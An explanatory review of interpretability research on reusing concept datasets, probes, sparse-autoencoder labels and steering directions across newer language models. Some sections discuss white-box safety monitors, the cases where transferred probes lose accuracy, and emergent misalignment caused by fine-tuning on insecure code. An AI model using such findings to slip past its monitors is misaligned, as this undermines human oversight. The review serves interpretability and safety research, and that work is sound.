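# Reusing old concept labels to interpret newer AI models

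## What is reused when an old concept dataset meets a new model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between input and output. Much of the work on language models looks at concepts such as harm, sarcasm or legal language. Researchers study whether a model represents a concept as it processes and generates text, where in the model this happens, and whether they can detect or change it. They need examples or descriptions of the concept, which take effort to make, so when they study a new model they usually reuse material prepared for an older one. This material is most often a concept-label dataset, a published set of texts or model features, each labeled with the concept it supposedly expresses. These datasets tend to stay frozen, meaning that nobody changes them after release, even as researchers apply them to newer models.

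Whether reuse is sound depends on what the researcher carries over. "Reuse" can mean carrying over a set of labelled sentences or a trained detector, and these become outdated at very different rates. Examining a model's internals requires its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and outsiders have those only for open models. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so any claim about larger closed systems is extrapolation.

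### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of the list depends on the model's design. It is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google that appear often in this literature. The individual numbers rarely stand for anything a person could name. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which a model encodes a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so any one neuron responds to many unrelated things.

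To find a concept, then, one has to look at combinations of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that does this. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, saves the activation $h$ at one layer for each text, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. The model itself does not change. A common score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

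A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which examples with and without a concept differ. The simplest recipe, difference in means or "DiffMean", needs no fitting:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

*Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a web page presenting datasets made for this purpose, describes the ideal input as one prompt with two answers that differ only in the concept, such as a verbose and a concise answer with otherwise the same meaning. If the two groups also differ in topic or tone, the subtraction includes that difference too, and the arithmetic provides no way to detect it. Besides detecting a concept, a direction can steer the model. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes pushes its output toward the concept.

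A single direction is not always enough to represent a concept. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAXBENCH* that one direction often suffices for a yes-or-no concept such as refusal, but "animals" and "countries" have many members, and the days of the week tend to lie on a circle. In their comparison of ten methods, flat regions of several dimensions steered more reliably than single directions.

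### Sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already chosen. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the concepts out of the model without choosing them first. In the standard form, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set out, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $a$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

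$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ toward $x$ while keeping $a$ sparse, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an entry in $a$, which shows how strongly it is active, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in activation space.

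Training produces features as numbered columns with no meaning attached. A language model then usually reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, called the feature label. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts many dictionaries of features, includes one with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. On average, about 121 of them are active at once. On the page for feature 12282, GPT-4o-mini's label is "references to various types of 'axes' and related terms", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's is "axe and axes". It is hard to tell from these labels whether the feature concerns lines on a graph, tools for chopping wood, or just the string of letters.

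A label written from the texts that activate a feature also does not establish how the feature affects the output. Arad and colleagues scored features of both Gemma 2 models separately on their input and output roles and found that features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model began repeating "school", as though completing a phrase that began with "primary".

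### Four things that can travel

Labelled texts are the most reliable material to reuse with a new model. A question about picking locks is about picking locks whichever model processes it, so a label that was correct originally is still correct. Researchers can run the texts through any model with readable activations and train a new probe on those activations. They still need to test whether the probe works and whether it detects the concept or only a pattern peculiar to the dataset.

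Activations collected from a single dataset reflect a good deal of that dataset along with the concept, as a test in *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper turned 337 public datasets into 44,387 labelled texts covering 94 concepts and abilities, for reuse on any model. In the test, run on 12 models, the task was to match activations for the same concept or ability across different source benchmarks, choosing among 16 options. With one benchmark on each side, the top match was right 20.6% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. Pooling three on each side raised this to 33.9%, and all 12 models improved.

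A trained probe or concept direction is a list of numbers that refers to one layer of one model, so it isn't guaranteed to work anywhere else. A direction from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries and can't be added to an activation of Gemma-2-9B, which has a different length. Even if the lengths matched, there would be no reason to expect two models that started training from different random numbers to use the same coordinates for the same concept. Researchers can fit a map between two models' activations, but they then have to test it.

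Reuse is harder with a successor model, which is trained from an earlier model by fine-tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. If the architecture stays the same, the old probe still runs and returns a number between 0 and 1. That number may no longer mean what it used to because of representational drift, a change in how the model's activations encode the same inputs. The output alone does not show whether this has happened, so users need to run labelled examples through the new model and score the probe again. If a team publishes its probe without the texts behind it, later users have no ready way to check it.

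A feature label has the narrowest validity of all, because it describes one feature of one dictionary. The feature is identified by its model, layer, dictionary and index, and if any of these changes, "feature 12282" refers to something unrelated. This is true even of two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the old labels could not simply be carried over, and in early 2026 Neuronpedia announced Gemma Scope 2, a new set of dictionaries for the newer family. The problem affects a lot of existing work, since by November 2026 Neuronpedia was advertising 1.3 million community explanations and 8.6 million neurons from nine models. A researcher can also run the old dictionary on a successor model. The index then still refers to the same dictionary entry, but the researcher needs to test whether the dictionary still reconstructs the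 activations and whether the feature still responds to the same texts.

The last thing that can be reused is the concept vocabulary, the list of concepts that a dataset or labelled dictionary contains and that a user can therefore search. Reusing the list is easy, because anyone can have a language model write texts for each concept and train probes on a new model. It is less clear whether the list covers the concepts that the new model represents. Feldhus and Kopf criticize early probing work for relying on fixed sets of concepts, which could miss representations that the model had learned on its own. Whole lists do still get reused. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) takes its 512 concepts and its evaluation questions from an earlier paper. The concepts fall into five classes: things people fear, subjects of expertise,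 personas, moods, and places someone may love. This list is reasonable for comparing steering methods, but it would be a poor inventory of what a model contains.

### Labels about the text and labels about the model

Labelled texts remain valid for a new model only if the labels describe the text itself. "This request is harmful" is such a label. People may disagree about it, but changing the model has no bearing on whether it is right. "This model answers correctly" depends on the model, and a better model will answer some of the questions that its predecessor got wrong. If a probe for upcoming errors were trained on the new model's activations using the old model's record of right and wrong answers, it would learn which questions the old model tended to get wrong. Reusing such a dataset properly means keeping the questions, having the new model answer them all, and marking the new answers.

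Some methods build this dependence into their labels. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines positive examples as inputs on which the model shows the desired behaviour, for instance after ten worked examples of a task, and negative examples as inputs on which it does not, for instance the bare prompt. On six tasks where the prompt contains the answer, such as picking the fruit out of a list of words, Llama 3.2 (3B) was right on 28% of bare prompts on average and on 52% for its best task, while Qwen3 (8B) averaged 3%. Bare prompts from these tasks are therefore more reliable negative examples for Qwen3 than for Llama.

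Quite a few concepts of interest to safety researchers don't fit neatly into either kind. Whether a sentence is false doesn't depend on the model, but whether a model is lying when it writes that sentence depends on what the model represents as true, which can change with training. The labels in a dataset of false statements therefore still hold for new models as labels of falsehood, but a researcher who uses them as labels of lying has to check what each new model represents as true.

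### AxBench's concepts, from Gemma 2 onwards

One family of datasets shows nearly all of this. *AxBench*, a benchmark Stanford NLP released in 2025, compares methods for detecting concepts in a model and for steering the model toward them. It drew its concepts from the labels Neuronpedia hosted for each feature in Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the Gemma 2 models.

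*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller set, Concept500. It has four parts, each with its own list of 500 concepts from one layer of a model: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The concepts range from topics ("terms related to apple trees") to rules ("include a telephone number in your response"). Each concept comes with 144 pairs of instructions and responses. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 of the responses and was told to include the concept in them. The other 72 answer different instructions and leave the concept out. Concept16K extends the collection to about 16,000 concepts, for methods that need more training data.

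Once GPT-4o-mini has written 72 texts about apple trees from a feature label, the texts are about apple trees even if the label described the feature badly. The concept no longer depends on the SAE dictionary it came from, so the dataset can be reused with a new model. A mistaken label still damages any experiment that scores the original SAE feature against the texts, but it does little harm to a new probe trained on the texts alone.

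For steering, a judge model marks each response from 0 to 2 on three counts: presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which falls to 0 if any of the three is 0. A response that raves about apple trees and ignores the question earns nothing.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues took 100 concepts from AxBench's layer-20 list for Gemma-2-9B and used them on the newer Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. They cited limited computing resources as the reason for using only 100. Their training method compares a response containing the concept with a neutral response to the same instruction. AxBench had no such pairs, so they still had to generate the neutral responses.

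Of seven papers from 2026 that use AxBench's concepts, four apply them only to Gemma 2. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains on Concept16K and tests on the 2B and 9B models. Ernst and colleagues ran their twelve other tasks on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, but used Gemma 2 for AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) kept the list of 500 concepts but replaced the texts with 72 new pairs per concept, written by DeepSeek-V3.2, in which both responses answer the same instruction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) still used the 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, which was by then more than two years old.

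Comparability explains the continued use of these concepts better than cost does. Stanford NLP puts the price of generating data at under $0.01 per concept, so 500 new concepts would cost less than $5. Wu and colleagues say they adopted the lists so they could compare their results with other AxBench results, and the benchmark's public leaderboard has columns only for the two Gemma 2 models at the four original layers. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that anybody thinks these are the right concepts to look for.

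The other three papers test models outside the Gemma 2 family. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) applies the first 100 concepts from the Gemma-2-9B layer-20 list to layer 32 of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from another company. The best steering vectors there scored 1.102, slightly above the 1.060 from simply prompting the model to include the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, with the full 500 concepts, steering scored 0.905 and prompting 1.075. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) borrows concepts but has the tested models write new examples. Its main experiments use a small Gemma model and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model that predates the borrowed concepts.

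*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports the widest transfer. It pooled Concept16K with a second version of the dataset, trained one steering module for each of six models, and tested the modules on concepts held out of training. The models were two each from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Gemma 2, the family that supplied the concepts, had no visible advantage. Its two models scored 1.51 and 1.52 on AxBench, while the other four scored between 1.55 and 1.62.

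This is good evidence that the texts and the vocabulary can be reused on new models. The scores don't show whether an old direction would have worked, because in all three papers the researchers computed the vectors or modules anew on each model. The judge also reads only the finished response, so a high score shows that training can get Qwen3 to write about apple trees, but not whether Qwen3 has anything inside it like the Gemma 2 feature that put apple trees on the list. Nor do the scores show whether Qwen3 has concepts that Gemma 2 lacked.

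The main experiments in these seven papers also use models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the newest model family in them is Qwen3, from 2025. Appapogu and colleagues studied a newer family, Qwen 3.5, alongside Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but they reused only AxBench's method of scoring a concept, not its concepts, and chose six of their own.

### Three ways of going stale

A probe, label or vocabulary is stale if it was adequate for an earlier model but isn't for the current one. A label that was wrong when it was written isn't stale, though the symptoms can look alike. A probe goes stale when the model's activations change so that the probe no longer fits them. A label goes stale when what it describes changes, such as when the new model correctly answers a question the old one got wrong, or when an old SAE feature starts responding to other texts. A vocabulary goes stale when it lacks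 something the new model has learned, even though every probe may still work and every label may still be true. Rerunning old tests can expose a stale probe or label but not a stale vocabulary, because the tests cover only concepts already in the vocabulary.

Researchers hold roughly three positions on reuse. Some think it works because texts carry over, models represent many concepts in similar enough ways, and starting from nothing each time wastes effort. Those who worry most about probes failing unnoticed hold that every probe must be rechecked after an update, however small the update looks. Others worry most about the list of concepts, and want each new model searched afresh with methods that don't start from earlier concepts. A person can consistently hold the first view about texts and the second about probes. The groups disagree about how much a good score on old concepts should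 reassure anyone about a new model, and about who pays for the extra checking.

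## The case for reusing labels and probes across models

On the most optimistic view, a probe or concept direction found in one model describes something other models also have. Researchers could then translate it into each new model's activations instead of finding it again, and they would do most of the labelling only once.

The case for reuse draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarizes it, models learn surprisingly similar representations even when they differ in architecture, training data and objective, and the similarity grows as the models improve. For example, if one model has close activations for two sentences about floods and a distant one for a soup recipe, another capable model should have the same pattern of distances, even if the numbers in its activations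 are different.

Two models' coordinates can differ enough that a vector copied unchanged from one to the other is useless or counterproductive. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separate training runs of a two-layer toy model and of Pythia-70m, a very small language model. It finds that independently trained models have coordinates rotated relative to each other, and that a steering vector copied without correction tends to push the second model the wrong way. Correcting this requires only fitting the rotation on one batch of activations and rotating the vector before adding it.

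Researchers dispute how far models converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a critique by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size alone. After they corrected for this, measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with scale, but agreement about each input's nearest neighbours still rose. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses the narrower claim that only local neighbourhoods converge, called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

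*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) raises a different doubt by comparing models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with CKA, a score of up to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a good part of the similarity must come from the shared architecture. The paper suggests that trained models represent their inputs alike but reason about them differently. If so, a label for positive sentiment, which describes a text, should carry over more easily than one for an upcoming mistake, which describes what the model is doing with the text.

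Similarity scores can't show whether a probe will work on another model, because a probe uses only one direction among thousands. To find out, researchers have to transfer the probe to the other model and test it there.

### Moving a direction through a linear map

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* with 11 instruction-tuned open models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gives 110 ordered pairs, each with a source model that supplies the tool and a target model in which the tool has to work.

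For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and saved the activation at the last token, at a matching relative depth. They then fitted a ridge regression, which finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts the target's activations $Y$ from the source's activations $X$:

$$W = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ corresponds to one prompt, with the average over all prompts subtracted. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps $W$ small where the prompts provide little information for fitting it.

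Next comes the tool. Their refusal direction is the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in the source model. Multiplying it by $W$ gives a direction in the target. If the two models handle refusal in corresponding ways, adding this direction should make the target refuse harmless requests, as adding its own refusal direction does. The researchers scored each attempt by its recovery,

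$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses with the carried direction, with its own ("native") direction, or with no direction added. Carried directions that work as well as native ones score 100%. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so the researchers dropped it as a target for refusal, which left 100 pairs.

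Recovery depended mostly on the prompts used to fit the map. A general map, fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, recovered 54% of refusal steering. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised average recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, recovered 2%. In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual with the general map, but replied "I can't help with that information" when the map was also fitted on the extra prompts.

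Armstrong and colleagues also moved two tools that read activations without changing them. One is a correctness direction, which scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). For this tool, $E$ is the share of questions answered correctly. The other is a sentiment probe for reviews, scored by plain accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

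| Map used to carry the tool | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General plus unlabelled task prompts (full set) | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
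| Target's own tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

A negative figure means that the carried direction picked the right answer less often than the model's ordinary word probabilities did. A hard enough push in any direction can change what a model writes, so the control row shows results for random directions of the same strength. These recovered at most 1% of refusal steering, so the effect comes from the carried direction.

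Model size made little difference for refusal. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and a direction from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model. Source model size mattered more for ARC. When the map included task prompts, every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% across targets, but the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89%.

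Transferring the refusal direction saves no labelling. Whoever picks the 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts has already labelled them, and could subtract one group's mean activation from the other's in the target model. That recovers 97%, against 103% for the transferred direction in the same comparison. The transfer is good evidence that refusal works in corresponding ways across models, but it doesn't give anyone with access to the target model a reason to transfer the direction.

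Reuse helps more with correctness and sentiment, because the map needs only unlabelled answers or reviews. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the carried direction recovered 88%, while a direction built in the target from the same questions scored −14%, worse than using no direction. But with labels for those 200 questions, the target's own direction would have reached 109%, and the researchers estimate that the carried one is worth about 25 labelled questions. For sentiment, a probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews beat one trained on 10 labelled reviews by 9 points, but with 256 reviews the labelled probe was about as good.

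The case for reusing old labels is stronger than the case for reusing old probes, because anyone who still has a reasonable number of labelled texts can usually do better by running them through the new model and building a new probe. Transferring an old probe is more attractive when the labelled texts are private or lost and only the probe and its source model are available.

### Coverage, and how to compute it

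Why do a few prompts matter so much? A regression can't learn anything about a direction along which its training data never vary. School maths problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them shrinks the refusal direction to almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score, which needs no labels from the target:

$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

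Here $\delta$ is the tool in the source model. To compute $c$, we split the tool into components along the perpendicular axes on which the training activations vary. Each axis has a strength $s$, the total squared variation of the prompts along it. We multiply each component by $s/(s+\lambda)$, and $c$ is how much of the tool's length remains.

Take a tool $(3, 4)$ in two dimensions, which has length 5. Suppose the data have strength 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the penalty is 1. The first component becomes $3 \times 100/101 \approx 2.97$ and the second $4 \times 1/2 = 2$. The new length is about 3.58, so

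$$c \approx 3.58 / 5 \approx 0.72.$$

The tool's larger component lies along the second axis, where the data vary little, and half of that component is lost. Adding prompts that vary along this axis until its strength reaches 24 raises the component to $4 \times 24/25 = 3.84$, the length to about 4.85, and the coverage to about 0.97.

The tool's angle changes as well as its length. If both models happened to use the same coordinates, the carried tool would point about 19 degrees away from the native one in the first case and less than 1 degree away in the second. For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two tools once random noise is averaged out, then

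$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2},$$

provided that the two models' activations really are related linearly, apart from noise, on the prompts in question. The number $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the true relation between them shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions.

In the experiments, coverage behaved like a threshold. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered only 4%. The general map fit this pattern, with a mediocre result on refusal (coverage 0.88) and a poor one on ARC (0.58). Across all maps, pairs and repeats, the rank correlation between coverage and success was 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for both correctness tests and 0.45 for sentiment.

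The coverage score is much less help in choosing a source model. With the general map held fixed, coverage had almost no correlation with how well refusal carried over between particular pairs of models (−0.05). Using the score also requires knowing what kind of text the tool works on, which is easy to get wrong. The general map's data included 600 ARC questions without answers, but the correctness direction works on questions and answers together. It may be hard to tell which prompts would cover a concept like deception during a long task.

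The same account explains earlier reports that maps between models break down on new subjects. Armstrong and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well their maps predict activations. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A map fitted on one of the nine domains scored 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine scored 0.47, but one fitted on eight still scored −0.62 on the ninth. These results support the Platonic hypothesis only conditionally, because a map can reveal agreement between two models on the kinds of text it was fitted on but is unreliable on other kinds.

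Transfer between models can also depend on how many layers are used. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its learned maps predicted each target layer's activations from a band of neighbouring source layers. When the maps could use only one source layer, the predicted activations were harder to match to the right prompts. A transfer that fails between two single layers might therefore work with several source layers.

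### Probes that read angles to shared examples

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, instead of fitting a map. The method runs the anchors through every model, then describes each new text by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. A text might lie 40 degrees from the first anchor, 75 degrees from the second, and so on. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model's activations.

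The full recipe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$, so nobody has to decide which layers of two models correspond. The coordinate for anchor $a_i$ is

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right).$$

Bakker and Louizos train a probe on these angles in one model, freeze it, and apply it to the angles from another. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels. Rotating a model's activation space leaves the angles unchanged, which removes the most obvious obstacle to copying a probe. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Ordinary probes copied from one to the other did no better than chance, while anchored probes transferred well.

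The main tests used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Anchored probes that predicted the right option on two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had an average AUC of 0.962 on the model they were trained on and 0.959 on other models. For SciQ, a science quiz, the figures were 0.994 and 0.992. Probes that predicted which option the model was about to choose transferred almost perfectly. This is some evidence against the idea that models share inputs but not reasoning, although choosing between two options may not take much reasoning.

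A harder test was to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would get a maths problem right. Probes from other models averaged an AUC of 0.752. When Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the other labelled models, without using the target's labels, the AUC rose to 0.780. Ordinary probes trained with labels on each target reached 0.779.

Transfer reduced performance more in safety monitoring, where the probes had to detect responses that a separate safety model, Llama Guard, had marked as unsafe. With the source chosen in the same way, AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful prompts, and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Real monitors have to run with few false alarms, and when Bakker and Louizos allowed only 10% of harmless cases to trigger one, the losses from transfer were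 larger than one would expect from the AUCs.

TruthfulQA was the clearest failure among the quiz datasets, where the score fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Most of the drop came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the six models on this dataset. Probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, even though a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B therefore contained the information, but in a form the other models' probes couldn't use.

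Transfer between model sizes was also asymmetric. An MMLU probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance, but even the small model's own probe scored only 0.682, so there was little signal to find. Small-to-large transfer is the useful direction for anyone hoping to develop probes on small, cheap models and use them on large ones.

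Bakker and Louizos also tried changing the model and the dataset together, as would happen if a company monitored a new model on private data. On quiz questions, AUC was still 0.861 with a selected source. For a probe trained on BeaverTails and applied to a new model on Toxic-chat, AUC was only 0.651. Many of the Toxic-chat conversations lay far from all the BeaverTails anchors, which looks like another form of the coverage problem.

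### Carrying a whole labelled dictionary

Moving probes to a new model one at a time saves modest effort. But a labelled SAE dictionary contains thousands of concepts, and training and labelling a new one for each model is expensive. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping one good dictionary and linking new models to it.

The "Concept Atlas" is a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 labelled features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Researchers run 500,000 text sequences through both Gemma and an unlabelled model, and record how strongly each atlas feature and each of the new model's own units responds to each sequence. They then fit a rotation, which may include a reflection, that lines up the two sets of responses. To look for chess in the new model, a user selects the atlas features with chess labels and applies the rotation to them. This gives a direction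 in the new model that the user can use to find chess-related units or steer the output.

Puri and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, small Qwen2.5 models, Ministral-8B and several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Translated features predicted which texts activated the original atlas feature, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86. In a second test, they took 454 units of one Llama layer, wrote texts for the concept each unit was supposed to encode, and searched for the unit using the atlas's response to those texts. The right unit nearly always ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear regression scored 0.03 on the same task, so the type of map matters a great deal.

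Puri and colleagues report that translated directions also worked for steering, though unevenly. The directions achieved 24% of the possible increase in concept-related output in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, and up to 85% when added to several layers of Llama at once. Random directions achieved less than 8%.

The AUC results measure agreement with the atlas feature, not whether its label is right. If the label "chess" was wrong for Gemma, the method copies the error to every model linked to the atlas. It also cannot label anything in the new model that has no counterpart in a dictionary for a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024.

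*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends the idea of a common reference by giving each model a pair of adapters that translate its activations into and out of a shared space. Probes trained in that space on data from four models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each. This shows that one probe can work on several models when all of them contributed training data, which is easier than working on a new model.

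### When carried tools fail

The most worrying failure involves emergent misalignment, a concept safety researchers care about more than sentiment. The term describes how training a model on insecure code, for example, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. Syed measured the effect by counting how many of 115 prompts, described in the paper as non-coding, drew responses containing code.

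In each model, Syed took the difference between the average activations of the fine-tuned and original versions. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model's activations removed the unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 responses, depending on the model. Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models, which gave 12 combinations. Six of them reduced the number of responses with unwanted code, by between 13 and 46.

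The carried directions changed behaviour, but apparently by disturbing the model in a general way. Syed compared each one with random directions of the same length, and required the random ones to have less than half its effect. All six carried directions failed this test. When the direction came from the same model, random ones did almost nothing in three of the four models, and in the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on the random seed.

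Armstrong and colleagues used the same kind of map with the same kind of control and got a clean result, so the difference must come from something in the set-up. Syed's maps came from 115 prompts, which is few for activations with thousands of entries. Steering strength may also matter. Syed appears to have used the carried vectors at whatever length the map produced, while Armstrong and colleagues set the strength separately for each target, at the lowest tested level where the target's own direction worked. These are guesses, because Armstrong and colleagues didn't test a misalignment direction. Until someone tests one with maps built from more prompts, their refusal result is weak grounds for trusting a carried misalignment direction.

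Syed's directions did better at detection, separating misaligned from ordinary activations with 77% to 90% accuracy on five pairs of models from different families. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap between reading and steering with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps between the models on neutral text, then tested truthfulness and sentiment on all six ordered pairs. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. The gap is partly an artefact of AUCs close to their ceiling, and nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Still, reading a concept seems to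 transfer more reliably than steering with it.

Probes for one concept can transfer well to a new model while probes for another fail. When Bakker and Louizos moved their probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the quiz probes transferred very well, but the maths-correctness probes had an AUC of 0.524, barely above guessing. A maths-correctness probe trained directly on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. This may have contributed to the failure, but the experiment can't separate it from other differences.

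The evidence on weak target models is mixed. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer declined as the target's accuracy on quiz questions fell. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal in which steering transferred for most concepts above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that. In their own two smallest targets, however, transfer recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering. Part of the disagreement could be because a fitted map can adjust to an unusual target, while anchored probes have to use the target's angles unchanged.

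### From one generation to the next

Most of these pairs mix models of similar age, but in practice people want to move tools from an old model to a new one. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) comes close to this with Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which has a different internal design. He and Jiralerspong trained networks to predict the average activation over an answer from one model's activations on the prompt. Qwen2.5's prompt activations predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations with an $R^2$ of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5's own prompt activations. For Gemma 4, which is from another company, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85.

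The old model's activations therefore contain most of the information needed to predict the new model's. However, He and Jiralerspong didn't test whether a concept probe carries over between generations. A rare concept may account for a tiny part of the variation in activations, and the forecast could miss that part entirely.

*VERS* (2026) tests a large jump in size within one generation, well past the 72 billion parameters where most of this evidence stops. It used linear maps to transfer a steering direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened their output and reduced expressions of doubt, though its strength had to be tuned for each model. A more ambitious tool, which describes activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description, carried over only in part. It preserved 63% of the variation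 in the small model's activations, but 33% to 39% in the 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter models.

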